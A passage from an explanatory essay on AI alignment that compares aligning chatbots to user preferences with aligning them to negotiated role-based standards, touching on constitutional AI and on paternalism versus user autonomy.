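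A developer also can't observe $\theta_t$ and has to infer it from what people say and do. If a person's answers change between January and June, her preferences may have changed, or the developer may have asked the questions differently. Keeping some questions identical would help distinguish these explanations, as would asking the same questions of similar people who don't use the system.

### Standards in place of preferences

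*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target even when they are stable. A ranking of two responses leaves out the reasons behind it. One person may prefer a gentle answer to a blunt one because she values kindness, and another because he wants to avoid a complaint. They give the same ranking but would want different things from a chatbot in a new situation.

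They also argue that some values may have no common scale. Someone may be unable to say how much kindness a given amount of honesty is worth, but a reward function that gives each response a single number requires an answer. Rational choice theory doesn't help decide which preferences deserve respect either, since a cruel preference can be as consistent as a kind one.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning AI systems with standards that suit their social role and that the people affected have negotiated. We already judge doctors and teachers partly in this way. A doctor should give the correct dose, no matter how many patients would prefer a longer explanation that gets it wrong. If a chatbot that gives medical information had to meet a similar standard, a serious error would rule out the more detailed answer, whether 40% or 70% of annotators preferred the accurate one.

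This makes the chatbot less dependent on the format of a comparison, but people still have to agree on the standards, and their agreement may depend on how they are asked. A committee might accept both "The assistant should respect users' choices" and "The assistant should protect users from harm", then find that the two conflict when a user wants to stop taking a medicine. Defenders can reply that there are far fewer standards than comparisons, so people can debate each standard openly and revise it when it works badly. People can also agree on a standard for different reasons, without first agreeing on how to rank values.

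It can also be hard to tell whose judgment a written standard reflects. In constitutional AI, an AI system judges responses by a written list of principles. Coyne points out that designers who choose fairly specific principles build in some of their own preferences. The system then draws on its training data to apply those principles, and that data may reflect independent moral reasoning, community opinion or both.

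People who think individuals should decide for themselves also object that a standard could override a choice someone made with full understanding. If a user knows the risks and wants a blunt answer without warnings, a standard that requires warnings puts the judgment of those who negotiated it above hers. Bernheim and Rangel, by contrast, set choices aside only when there is evidence that someone misunderstood the options, and they keep broader paternalism for extreme cases such as dementia.

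A standard can set only minimum requirements and leave such choices to the user. A medical chatbot might have to state doses correctly and mention dangerous interactions, while users decide how long and how gentle its answers should be. The developer would still need to know how much detail people want when they don't specify a length, and separate ratings might again give a different answer from side-by-side comparisons.
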